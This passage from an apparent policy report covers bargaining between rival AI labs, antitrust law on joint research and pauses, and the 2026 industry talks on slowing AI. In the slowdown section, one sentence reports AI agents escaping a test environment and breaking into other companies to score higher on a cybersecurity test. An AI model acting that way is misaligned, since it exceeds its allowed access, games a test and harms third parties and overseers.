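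Private information doesn't prevent a deal if both sides know that a deal would benefit them both. If the owner would always accept less than 40 and the rival would always pay more than 60, a fixed price of 50 always suits both. Private information should therefore be the greatest obstacle when the range of acceptable prices is narrow, as in a deal to close one of two equal labs in the first section's race.

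A neutral expert could inspect both labs and report only a valuation. Shared ownership also helps. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that partners with roughly equal stakes can always transfer the business to whichever of them values it most. A partner who may either buy or sell has less reason to misstate the value.

### Showing an idea gives it away

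A lab could instead prove its progress by showing its rival the research. But as Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, a buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth until it has seen the idea, and by then it has no need to pay. Patents protect finished inventions, but often not unfinished research or practical know-how.

Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, replied that an inventor without a patent can still earn a good share of the profit. Suppose an idea is worth 100 to a company if no other company has it, and 44 to each of two companies if both have it. The inventor shows it to one company and asks for payment. If that company refuses, the inventor can take the idea to a competitor, which would reduce its value to the first company from 100 to 44. The first company therefore has good reason to pay the inventor not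 to share the idea.

The inventor's threat works only if there is a second company to sell to. Carrying it out would also give more companies the technology, which could be worse than no deal if the technology is dangerous.

Labs can sometimes demonstrate what a system does without revealing how they built it, but AI developers are cautious even about this. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

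### Licensing before the talks

A bargain can waste value even when the parties hide nothing and can write complete contracts. In *Bargaining in Patent Licensing with Inefficient Outcomes*, Tauman, Weiss and Zhao study a monopolist and an outside innovator whose technology is useless to the monopolist but would let new firms enter its market. The monopolist will pay more for the patent than any entrant would, so the obvious deal is that the monopolist buys the patent and shelves it.

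An innovator with little bargaining power may license some entrants first. This reduces the total profit available to share, but it makes the innovator's threat worse for the monopolist. In one example with a linear demand curve, an innovator that had sold no licences would sell two if the talks failed. An innovator that had already sold one would sell three more, because it would no longer bear the full loss when each new licence reduced the value of the others.

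The table uses profits that fit this example. A monopolist earns 100, and all sellers have the same costs. The table also assumes that the talks take no time and that the innovator gets a quarter of what the two sides gain by agreeing.

| | Talks first | One licence sold first |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants if the talks fail | 2 | 4 |
| Monopolist's profit if the talks fail | 25 | 11 |
| Sellers in the market after a deal | 1 | 3 |
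| Innovator's total income | 56 | 60 |
| Monopolist's profit after paying for the patent | 44 | 15 |
| Total for the two | 100 | 75 |

In the second column, the innovator gets 25 from its first licensee and about 35 from the monopolist. The monopolist then sells another licence itself, because it already has a competitor and the fee exceeds the profit it loses. The innovator gains about 4 by licensing first, and the monopolist loses about 28.

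The monopolist would do better to promise the innovator 60 at the outset and keep 40, but in the model it cannot commit to this before the innovator acts. Tauman and colleagues argue that the chance of a second meeting need not solve the problem, because the monopolist gains by dragging out the talks while it has the market to itself. An innovator with more bargaining power would talk first, but in this example it would need to get more than about 43 percent of the gain from agreeing.

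They give the example of Keurig, which owned the patent on a type of single-serving coffee capsule. Keurig sold four licences in 2001, before Green Mountain Coffee Roasters completed its purchase of the company in 2006. Green Mountain then bought the other four licensees in 2009 and 2010. They acknowledge that the example is an imperfect fit, and it does not show that Keurig sold the licences to get a better price. Customers also benefit from this kind of failure to agree, because they have more sellers to choose from.

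### Promises that lose their force

Ending a race usually makes one side weaker. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a similar problem between states. A state that is growing stronger may promise to treat its rival fairly, but nothing obliges it to keep the promise once it has the advantage. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still can.

If the prize is again 100, each lab's costs are 15 and both are equally likely to win, each expects 35 from racing. B agrees to close its lab in return for half the prize when A finishes. By then, B's researchers will have left and it can no longer threaten to compete. If B suspects that A will find a way to pay only 20, it will refuse to stop unless it also gets at least 15 upfront.

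Paying at the start removes the problem if A can raise the money. If it can't, A could give B shares in the project, which would be harder to take back than a promise. B could also keep a small team ready to restart, although this would use up some of the savings.

Companies can go to court, which makes their promises stronger than those between states. But a court needs terms it can interpret and evidence it can check. It can enforce a payment of $50 million much more easily than a promise to share influence over a technology that nobody has yet built.

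A contract may also fail when one party gets a new owner. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding assistant that Elon Musk's SpaceX was buying for $60 billion. *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI said it did not trust the new owner and cited alleged breaches of contract by other Musk companies. A long pause agreed between rivals would face the same risk, although Cursor was a customer and its contract was not meant to end a race.

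### Holdouts and outsiders

When a buyer wants to end a race with several rivals, each rival may prefer to be the last to sell. Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization through Acquisition*, showed that this can stop one firm from buying up an industry even when a monopoly would raise total profits.

Suppose three firms earn 25 each, two would earn 44 each and a monopolist would earn 100. One firm tries to buy the other two. Each target knows that if it refuses while the other sells, it will be one of two firms left and earn 44. The buyer must therefore pay each target about 44, which leaves it about 12, less than the 25 it earns now. If the industry had started with only two firms, the buyer could pay its rival 44 and keep 56.

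The buyer can make each purchase conditional on the other. If either firm refuses, neither is bought and the refusing firm still earns 25, so the buyer could in principle pay each firm 25 and keep 50. But each seller can now block the deal alone and may demand more, as Elias Howe did in the sewing machine pool.

Each established firm may also wait for another to pay to keep a newcomer out, as with purchases of a rival's project. Tauman and colleagues cite a model by Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu in which sometimes no established firm pays enough, so an entrant gets the licence.

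Outsiders who keep racing weaken a deal even if all its members cooperate. When two of the three labs in the first section's race combined, the lab they left out gained about twice as much as the pair. Rivals could agree to resume work if an outsider reached a stated milestone, but they would have to keep their teams together and might argue about whether the outsider had reached it. Including every rival would leave no outsiders but increase the antitrust risk. Companies' public statements about slowing AI have already become evidence in a lawsuit (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

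### Stakes that money cannot divide

Some rivals care who wins as well as how much they earn. Two laboratories can split the income from an invention more easily than they can split control over how people use it. Fearon considered indivisible stakes a possible cause of war but doubted that they explained much, because states can usually trade concessions on other issues. His argument is weaker for a race in which the rivals fear each other's victory more than they value the income.

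Suppose each lab still values the income from winning at 100 but also counts its rival's victory as a harm of 200. With equal chances of winning and costs of 15 each, each lab expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 15 = −65 from racing. B will step aside only for a payment of at least 135, because stepping aside makes A's victory certain. A would pay up to 165 to be sure of winning. Both would therefore prefer a deal, but the project earns only 100, so A would have to find the rest of the payment elsewhere.

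Fear of the rival also makes overconfidence more damaging. A harm of h from losing has the same effect on the condition for agreement as a larger prize:

p_A + p_B − 1 > (c_A + c_B) / (V + h)

With h = 200, the right side falls from 30 percent to 10 percent. Two labs that each expect a 60 percent chance of winning can no longer settle, though they could when only money was at stake. If racing causes a danger that both labs recognise, that danger adds to what they stand to lose by continuing and makes a deal more likely.

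A contract can partly divide control. It could give the losing side seats on the board, a veto over certain uses, or a published set of rules that the winner must follow. These terms bring back the problem of promises that lose their force, because the winner will be in a strong position to ignore them.

### The 2023 merger approach

In the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined both. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) attributes this account to two people briefed on the talks.

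Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member at the time of the talks, described them under oath in October 2025 as a witness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (2025), the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. It came up the weekend after Altman's dismissal, probably on Saturday, November 18. The board then held a call with Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic.

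Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited, but the talks continued "extremely briefly" and ended because of "practical obstacles" that Anthropic had raised. When a lawyer asked what the obstacles were, he said he did not know. Reuters reported that he confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that the board and Anthropic had met about the proposal.

Witnesses disagree about other details. Sutskever did not know whether Anthropic or Helen Toner, another board member, had made the first contact. He remembered Toner as the most supportive member and himself as the only one opposed. In a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes, Toner denied arranging the call and disputed his memory of the other members' views. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial, reports Toner's testimony that the board discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive, which she thought "an option worth considering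 among our set of difficult options".

The evidence therefore shows that the talks ended on Anthropic's side, but not why. Marketing AI Institute suggests that the obstacles probably involved the companies' complex agreements with investors. This is a guess, though a plausible one, since both companies had outside investors whose rights a merger would have affected.

Sutskever's testimony suggests that doubt about whether staff would stay may also have been an obstacle. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Microsoft proposed to hire Altman and other employees. The board could offer Anthropic control of OpenAI, but it could not promise that the researchers would stay. If Anthropic's leaders foresaw this, they had reason to doubt what they would get.

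The proposed merger would have put Anthropic in charge, so control was clearly at stake. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea but gave no reason except that he did not want the merger. Anthropic withdrew even though it would have gained control, so the talks cannot be assumed to have ended over a dispute about control.

None of this testimony includes either company's estimate of its chance of winning a race, so we cannot use the case to test the optimism condition. The board was also trying to resolve a leadership crisis within days. Two stable companies with months to negotiate might have got further, or might not have opened talks at all.

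### The unfinished testing agreement

The second case involved a much smaller commitment. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a contract to test each other's models. Neither company would have had to slow down or share its research plans, so they would not have needed to agree on who was ahead.

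*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of the report, gives the reported terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in 2026. Each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses and possible dangers. They would have tested only models already on sale, through an API, the interface software developers use to access a model. Each company promised not to keep the other's data.

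Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a second-hand account that the deal reached the contract stage and the companies then abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests three obstacles, but the account doesn't document any of them as a cause.

One obstacle to agreement is that letting a rival test a model would reveal trade secrets, which is a version of Arrow's problem. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The reported terms would have reduced both risks. They excluded unreleased models, customers could already question the released ones, and a company that kept no data would have had little to train on. Each company would still have had to trust the other to delete the data it collected, and a thorough test could have revealed weaknesses that ordinary customers had missed.

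Ehsan's third suggestion is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. Musk, who had proposed a similar exchange of tests, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". Liability may be the most plausible of the three explanations, because the reported terms do not mention any protection against it, but this is still a guess.

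The obstacles to agreement can sometimes be overcome. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025 and published the results, though a one-off exercise commits a company to much less than a binding contract. Ehsan argues that voluntary testing is unstable because companies that take part create a record of known risks, which those that stay out avoid. Legally requiring every developer to test would remove that disadvantage, but the fixed cost would weigh more heavily on smaller labs.

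## What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law is fairly lenient towards licences and joint research, because these usually let rivals do something they could not do alone. It is much stricter about promises to do less, and much of the gain from ending a race comes from such promises.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 covers acquisitions. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and a separate regulation covers mergers.

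| Deal | Usual treatment in the United States | Usual treatment in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to a rival | Rule of reason | Exempt up to a combined market share of 20 percent, if it has no forbidden terms |
| Research joint venture | Rule of reason, by statute | Exempt up to a combined share of 25 percent, on conditions |
| Purchase of a rival | Illegal if it may substantially lessen competition | Illegal if it would significantly impede effective competition |
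| Payment to a patent challenger to stay out | Rule of reason, since *Actavis* | Illegal by its nature if only a shared interest in not competing explains the payment |
| Patent pool | Rule of reason | Individual assessment |
| Agreement to research more slowly | Possibly illegal per se | Illegal by its nature if that is its main purpose |
| Exit pledge by one company alone | Outside section 1, which needs an agreement | Outside Article 101, for the same reason |

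### Agreements under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, read literally, would ban almost any contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that an agreement harms competition. The defendant can then point to a benefit to competition, such as a new product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

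Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. These are illegal per se, whatever the parties' reasons. But if a genuine joint project reasonably needs a restriction that would be illegal on its own, courts can still judge the restriction under the rule of reason. For example, two labs that share secret methods might agree not to use each other's secrets in competing projects.

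The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, but it generally brings criminal charges only against plain cartels. A convicted company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. A court can raise the fine to twice the gain or loss that the crime caused. The FTC can bring civil cases under its own statute.

State attorneys general and private parties can also sue and claim three times their loss. If a slowdown cost customers $200 million, the participants would owe $600 million. Each participant is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others contribute, so a small lab could have to pay a large lab's share. Private plaintiffs don't have to wait for the government to act. *Buist v. Anthropic*, a Sherman Act lawsuit, is already testing AI companies' statements about slowing down.

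A company that stops by itself makes no agreement, so it does not break section 1. However, courts can infer an agreement from what companies tell each other and then do. The FTC has also taken action against companies that invited a rival to collude, even when the rival did not accept. A pledge to stop is therefore safer if it doesn't ask competitors to make the same promise.

### Purchases under the Clayton Act

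Section 7 prohibits a purchase of shares or assets if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The plaintiff must show that harm is reasonably probable, as the FTC did in the Edwards case, but need not prove that the buyer intended it. An exclusive licence can count as a purchase of assets, so the FTC could challenge Sanofi's deal with Maze.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act carries no criminal penalties. The usual remedy is an injunction before the deal closes or an order to sell the acquired business afterwards. States and private parties can also sue. A late challenge does little to help if the buyer has already shut a laboratory, because a court can order the sale of patents and equipment but can't easily bring back a research team that has left.

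### Registered research ventures

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it worried that antitrust law was discouraging joint research, and extended the Act to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge any venture that fits the Act's definition under the rule of reason, even if its members haven't told the government about it. If they have registered the venture, the Act also limits the damages they can owe.

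To register, the members must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. The notice names the members and describes the venture and its goals, and the government publishes a summary. A plaintiff who wins can then recover only its actual loss, with interest and legal costs, so the $600 million in the example falls to $200 million. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may have to pay the venture's legal costs. These protections also apply under similar state laws.

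A registered venture can still lose in court, and a judge can order it to stop. The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notice, so members who widen the project without updating the notice risk triple damages. The Act also doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need.

The Act also does not cover restrictions on members' other research, except those reasonably needed to stop a member from misusing the venture's secrets. This exclusion matters more for ending a race, because labs could register a joint programme of safety research, but the Act would not protect a promise to close their own programmes. SEMATECH avoided this problem because it did not limit its members' own research.

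### The withdrawn guidelines

For 24 years, companies could also consult guidelines that the two US agencies issued in April 2000. These included what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones". One covered most collaborations with no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent organisations could do closely comparable work. Two labs could therefore combine their research with little fear of a federal challenge if the field had five capable labs, but they could not rely on this zone if it had only four.

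The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines were no longer reliable for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They issued no replacement. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department, under new leadership, asked for comments on possible new guidance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

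The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued a replacement since. The withdrawal removed the clearest official statement of how many competing research projects are enough, but it did not change the law that courts apply.

### European exemptions for research and licensing

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it brings real efficiencies, gives consumers a fair share of them, contains no unnecessary restrictions, and leaves competition in a substantial part of the market. Otherwise, the European Commission can fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. National authorities also enforce Article 101, and victims can sue for their actual loss.

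Companies don't have to prove all four conditions each time. A block exemption presumes that a whole category of agreements meets them. For research, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) took effect in July 2023 and lasts 12 years. Its main conditions are these:

- All members get full access to the final results, both for further research and for commercial use. The parties can limit commercial access if they specialise in different tasks or markets.
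- If the members won't exploit the results jointly, each also gets access to the others' existing know-how where it cannot use the results without it.
- Members that compete have a combined market share of no more than 25 percent when they sign.
- The agreement leaves members free to do research in unrelated fields, and in the same field once the project ends. With some exceptions, it also doesn't fix prices or limit output.

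The exemption covers the whole research period. If the members exploit the results jointly, it lasts another seven years from the first sale, and longer if their combined market share stays within the limit. An agreement that doesn't meet these conditions may still be legal, but it has to be assessed individually.

The 25 percent limit does not apply to research on a product that would create entirely new demand, since there is no existing market in which to measure shares. The European Commission's guidelines remove most of the freedom this would give rivals racing towards a new technology, using a hypothetical example that closely resembles an innovation race.

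Companies A and B are each about 18 months from selling a new electronic component, and nobody else is developing one. Both expect that the second to launch will not recover its research costs. They form a joint venture to finish A's prototype, B drops its own, and both will sell the result. They expect to finish in less than a year. The block exemption initially covers the joint venture, but the Commission would probably withdraw the exemption and prohibit the deal. Customers would get the component at least six months sooner, but they would lose B's version and the competition between the two projects.

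This result is strict. In the race model, joint control delays the invention, whereas A and B would speed it up and still probably fail the test. Under the guidelines, money saved by dropping a project also does not count as a benefit to consumers unless the product is likely to arrive sooner or the research is more likely to succeed. The deals in the first section's example were profitable only because they saved research costs, so little could be said in their defence.

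A and B can lawfully combine their work if enough outsiders are developing competing products, and their decision to drop one project stays lawful even if the outsiders later fail. In another of the guidelines' examples, two makers of a vehicle component have a combined market share of 35 percent, which is too high for the block exemption. Their joint research would probably still be lawful, because three other significant manufacturers compete with them and the industry regularly brings out new versions.

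#### The 2026 licensing rules

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026) replaced the EU's previous rules on technology licences on May 1, 2026, and will run until April 2038. It exempts a licence between two competitors if their combined market share is no more than 20 percent, or between two non-competitors if neither has more than 30 percent. A technology with no sales yet counts as having no market share, which could help labs that agree on an ex ante licence.

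A licence between competitors loses the exemption if it restricts either party's research, unless the restriction is the only way to keep the licensed know-how secret. The regulation also does not exempt some individual clauses, such as a grant-back clause that obliges the licensee to grant exclusive rights to its improvements. This limits the use of grant-backs against a rival's research. The regulation does not cover patent pools.

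The wording of a licence therefore matters. Gallini's fixed-fee licence makes the rival's research unprofitable but contains no forbidden restriction, because the rival remains free to do the research. A clause requiring the rival to stop would lose the exemption, even though it would have the same effect. However, the leader in Gallini's model is a monopolist and would exceed the 20 percent limit, so its licence would need an individual assessment whatever its wording.

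### Agreeing to research more slowly

Most cartels set a price or withdraw an existing product. An agreement to slow down research does neither, and it may leave every laboratory open. But it delays whatever the research would have produced, and each party accepts it only because its rivals do the same. The two best-known cases concern pollution from cars.

#### The American carmakers

By the 1960s exhaust fumes were causing severe smog in Los Angeles, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on cleaner vehicles. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the department accused the defendants of cooperating in "hindering and delaying" the technology since as early as 1953.

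The companies had signed a cross-licensing agreement in 1955 to share their patents on pollution-control equipment, so, as in the aircraft pool, no member could gain much of a lead by inventing something better. Unlike a better engine, cleaner exhaust was likely to bring a carmaker little extra revenue, because most of the benefit went to people who had not bought the car. And if one company proved that a device worked, regulators might require all of them to fit it. The companies therefore had an unusually strong shared interest in moving slowly.

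The government charged the automakers under section 1 with eliminating competition in research, development, manufacture and installation, and in buying patents from outsiders. The parties negotiated for eight months before publishing a proposed settlement on September 11, 1969, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. The court entered it on October 29. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine.

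The consent decree that settled the case barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The second ban went further than a court would usually go, because US law normally protects joint lobbying. It addressed a real problem, because regulators who hear the same answer from every company have no independent way to learn what is possible.

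States and private parties then brought their own cases. Several states complained to the U.S. Supreme Court that the conspiracy had harmed their economies and their citizens' health. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a 1973 ruling in the later litigation, records that the plaintiffs relied on the 1955 agreement and other "somewhat undefined" acts of delay, and conceded that the lawsuit did not concern proof of any specific delay. The case therefore shows that the government will treat an agreement to delay a technology as an antitrust offence, but not how long the agreement delayed it.

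#### The German carmakers

Forty years later, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group were developing diesel cars that inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more fluid cleans its exhaust better but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged estimates of average fluid consumption (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021).

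All the cars could meet the legal limits, but the Commission objected that the companies had removed the uncertainty about whether a competitor would do better than the law required. In July 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, as EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reports. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. All three companies acknowledged their part and settled.

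This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. The Commission cut the fines by 20 percent because the legal theory was new, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*. Companies that make a similar agreement now are unlikely to get the same discount.

The Commission classed the agreement as illegal by its nature, so it did not have to prove that any car polluted more as a result. According to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW consistently fitted larger tanks than the companies had discussed. The agreement may therefore have done less damage than its terms suggest, but that was no defence.

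The Commission's competition department also listed the carmakers' cooperation that it saw no reason to act against: developing dosing software together, agreeing on a standard filler neck, writing minimum quality requirements for parts, and preparing a common position on future legislation. None of this appeared to limit how well a car cleaned its exhaust, and each company stayed free to use other technologies or set higher requirements. On the department's reasoning, rivals may agree on a minimum standard but risk a fine if they agree not to exceed a certain level.

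### Safety as a defence

Companies that slow research because it is dangerous have a better motive than the carmakers did, but US courts may not accept it as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the society's ethical rule that barred engineers from quoting a price until a client had chosen them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap work and unsafe structures. The Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy.

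The Court held that under the rule of reason, only an agreement's effect on competition matters, and that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It did not deny that bad engineering kills people, but a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that less competition would make its market safer. If competition is too dangerous in some industry, Congress has to make the exception.

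Narrow safety standards can still be lawful because they often help competition. Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex product. A shared test lets them compare products, and lets a company that has invested in safety prove it. The Court accepted that ethical rules may promote competition and so satisfy the rule of reason. The society's rule failed because it kept prices from clients, which made comparison harder.

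A good standard also needs a fair procedure. In the 1980s makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a standards meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found an antitrust violation, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying. Fire safety was a legitimate subject for a standard, but companies with a financial interest in excluding plastic had controlled the outcome.

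#### How far a pause could go

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose AI model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

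- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failure would still stop another company's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se.

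The terms that would make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement. A company with good lawyers may therefore prefer a weak scheme to an effective one. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a closely monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on outsiders. That is possible, but *Professional Engineers* leaves courts little room for such leniency, and a company that relied on it would risk triple damages.

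A shared test that models must pass before release is much closer to the carmakers' minimum quality requirements. It may delay a model that fails, but every company remains free to release one that passes. An agreement not to train models above a certain size sets a maximum, like the coordinated tank sizes. A statute that required developers to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem, as Felstead notes, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Section 708 offers another defence, but only for agreements that the government approves and supervises.

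### Asking the agencies first

Companies can ask the US antitrust agencies about a plan before they carry it out. The Justice Department states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to sue over the plan. It can change its mind later, but it has traditionally not brought criminal charges over conduct that a company fully disclosed and the department cleared. The FTC issues advisory opinions on novel questions or matters of public importance, and its staff can answer other requests.

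These letters have worked well for patent pools. In 1997 the Justice Department cleared a pool for MPEG-2, a video compression standard. An independent expert checked that each patent was essential to the standard, and owners could still license their patents separately. Both safeguards limit the harm from pooling substitute patents.

Many antitrust experts would use the same procedure for AI. In November, a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether agreements to slow AI for safety reasons need special protection. Most panellists opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, including prompt review letters. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety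 Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

A review can take months, which could be a problem because AI models change quickly. The agencies can move faster when they choose to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised answers within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

A letter protects companies only from the agency that wrote it. State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and foreign authorities can still sue or investigate. The letter also covers only the conduct the companies described, so a letter clearing joint safety tests would not protect them if they later agreed to delay a model that had passed.

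## The AI developers' 2026 talks on slowing down

In 2026 the leading AI companies began publicly discussing an agreement to slow their research. Such agreements between competitors are among the hardest to defend under antitrust law. The companies feared that AI systems were taking over so much of the work of building their successors that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. By early December several companies had backed a slower pace in principle, but they were still making separate proposals about what to limit.

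### The June essay and the July statement

On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and it could verify this, but it did not promise to stop.

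According to Felstead, Anthropic's conditions for a pause are that several well-funded labs in more than one country stop on the same terms, and that each checks that the others have stopped. The labs would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would only change who was in front. The failure of an earlier appeal supports this caution. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

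On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them signed. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company had helped shape the statement's wording.

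The statement asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, and someone other than a competitor to check that it was happening.

In a letter on September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to coordinate their pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). A week later, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist also thought development needed to slow.

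### What Amodei proposed and how his rivals replied

On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
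3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make the models safer. He acknowledged that some of the second step would be "legally challenging", and suggested that the government mediate, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

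Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping. Two days after the essay, he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

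The executives had therefore agreed that coordination was a good idea, but their reported replies included no maximum rate of progress, no starting date and no penalty for a company that went faster. Only Anthropic made a firm commitment, and it covered only the first step.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on September 18 in a federal court in northern California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they seek triple damages and an injunction.

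The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. As Stan reports, they describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* makes a good motive a weak defence.

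The alleged harm is that subscribers get less for their money when models improve more slowly. Suppose a slowdown delays a better model by three months, and the improvement would be worth $5 a month to each of ten million subscribers. They would lose $150 million, and the companies would owe $450 million after the damages were tripled. The real figure would be much harder to establish, since nobody can observe the models that faster research would have produced.

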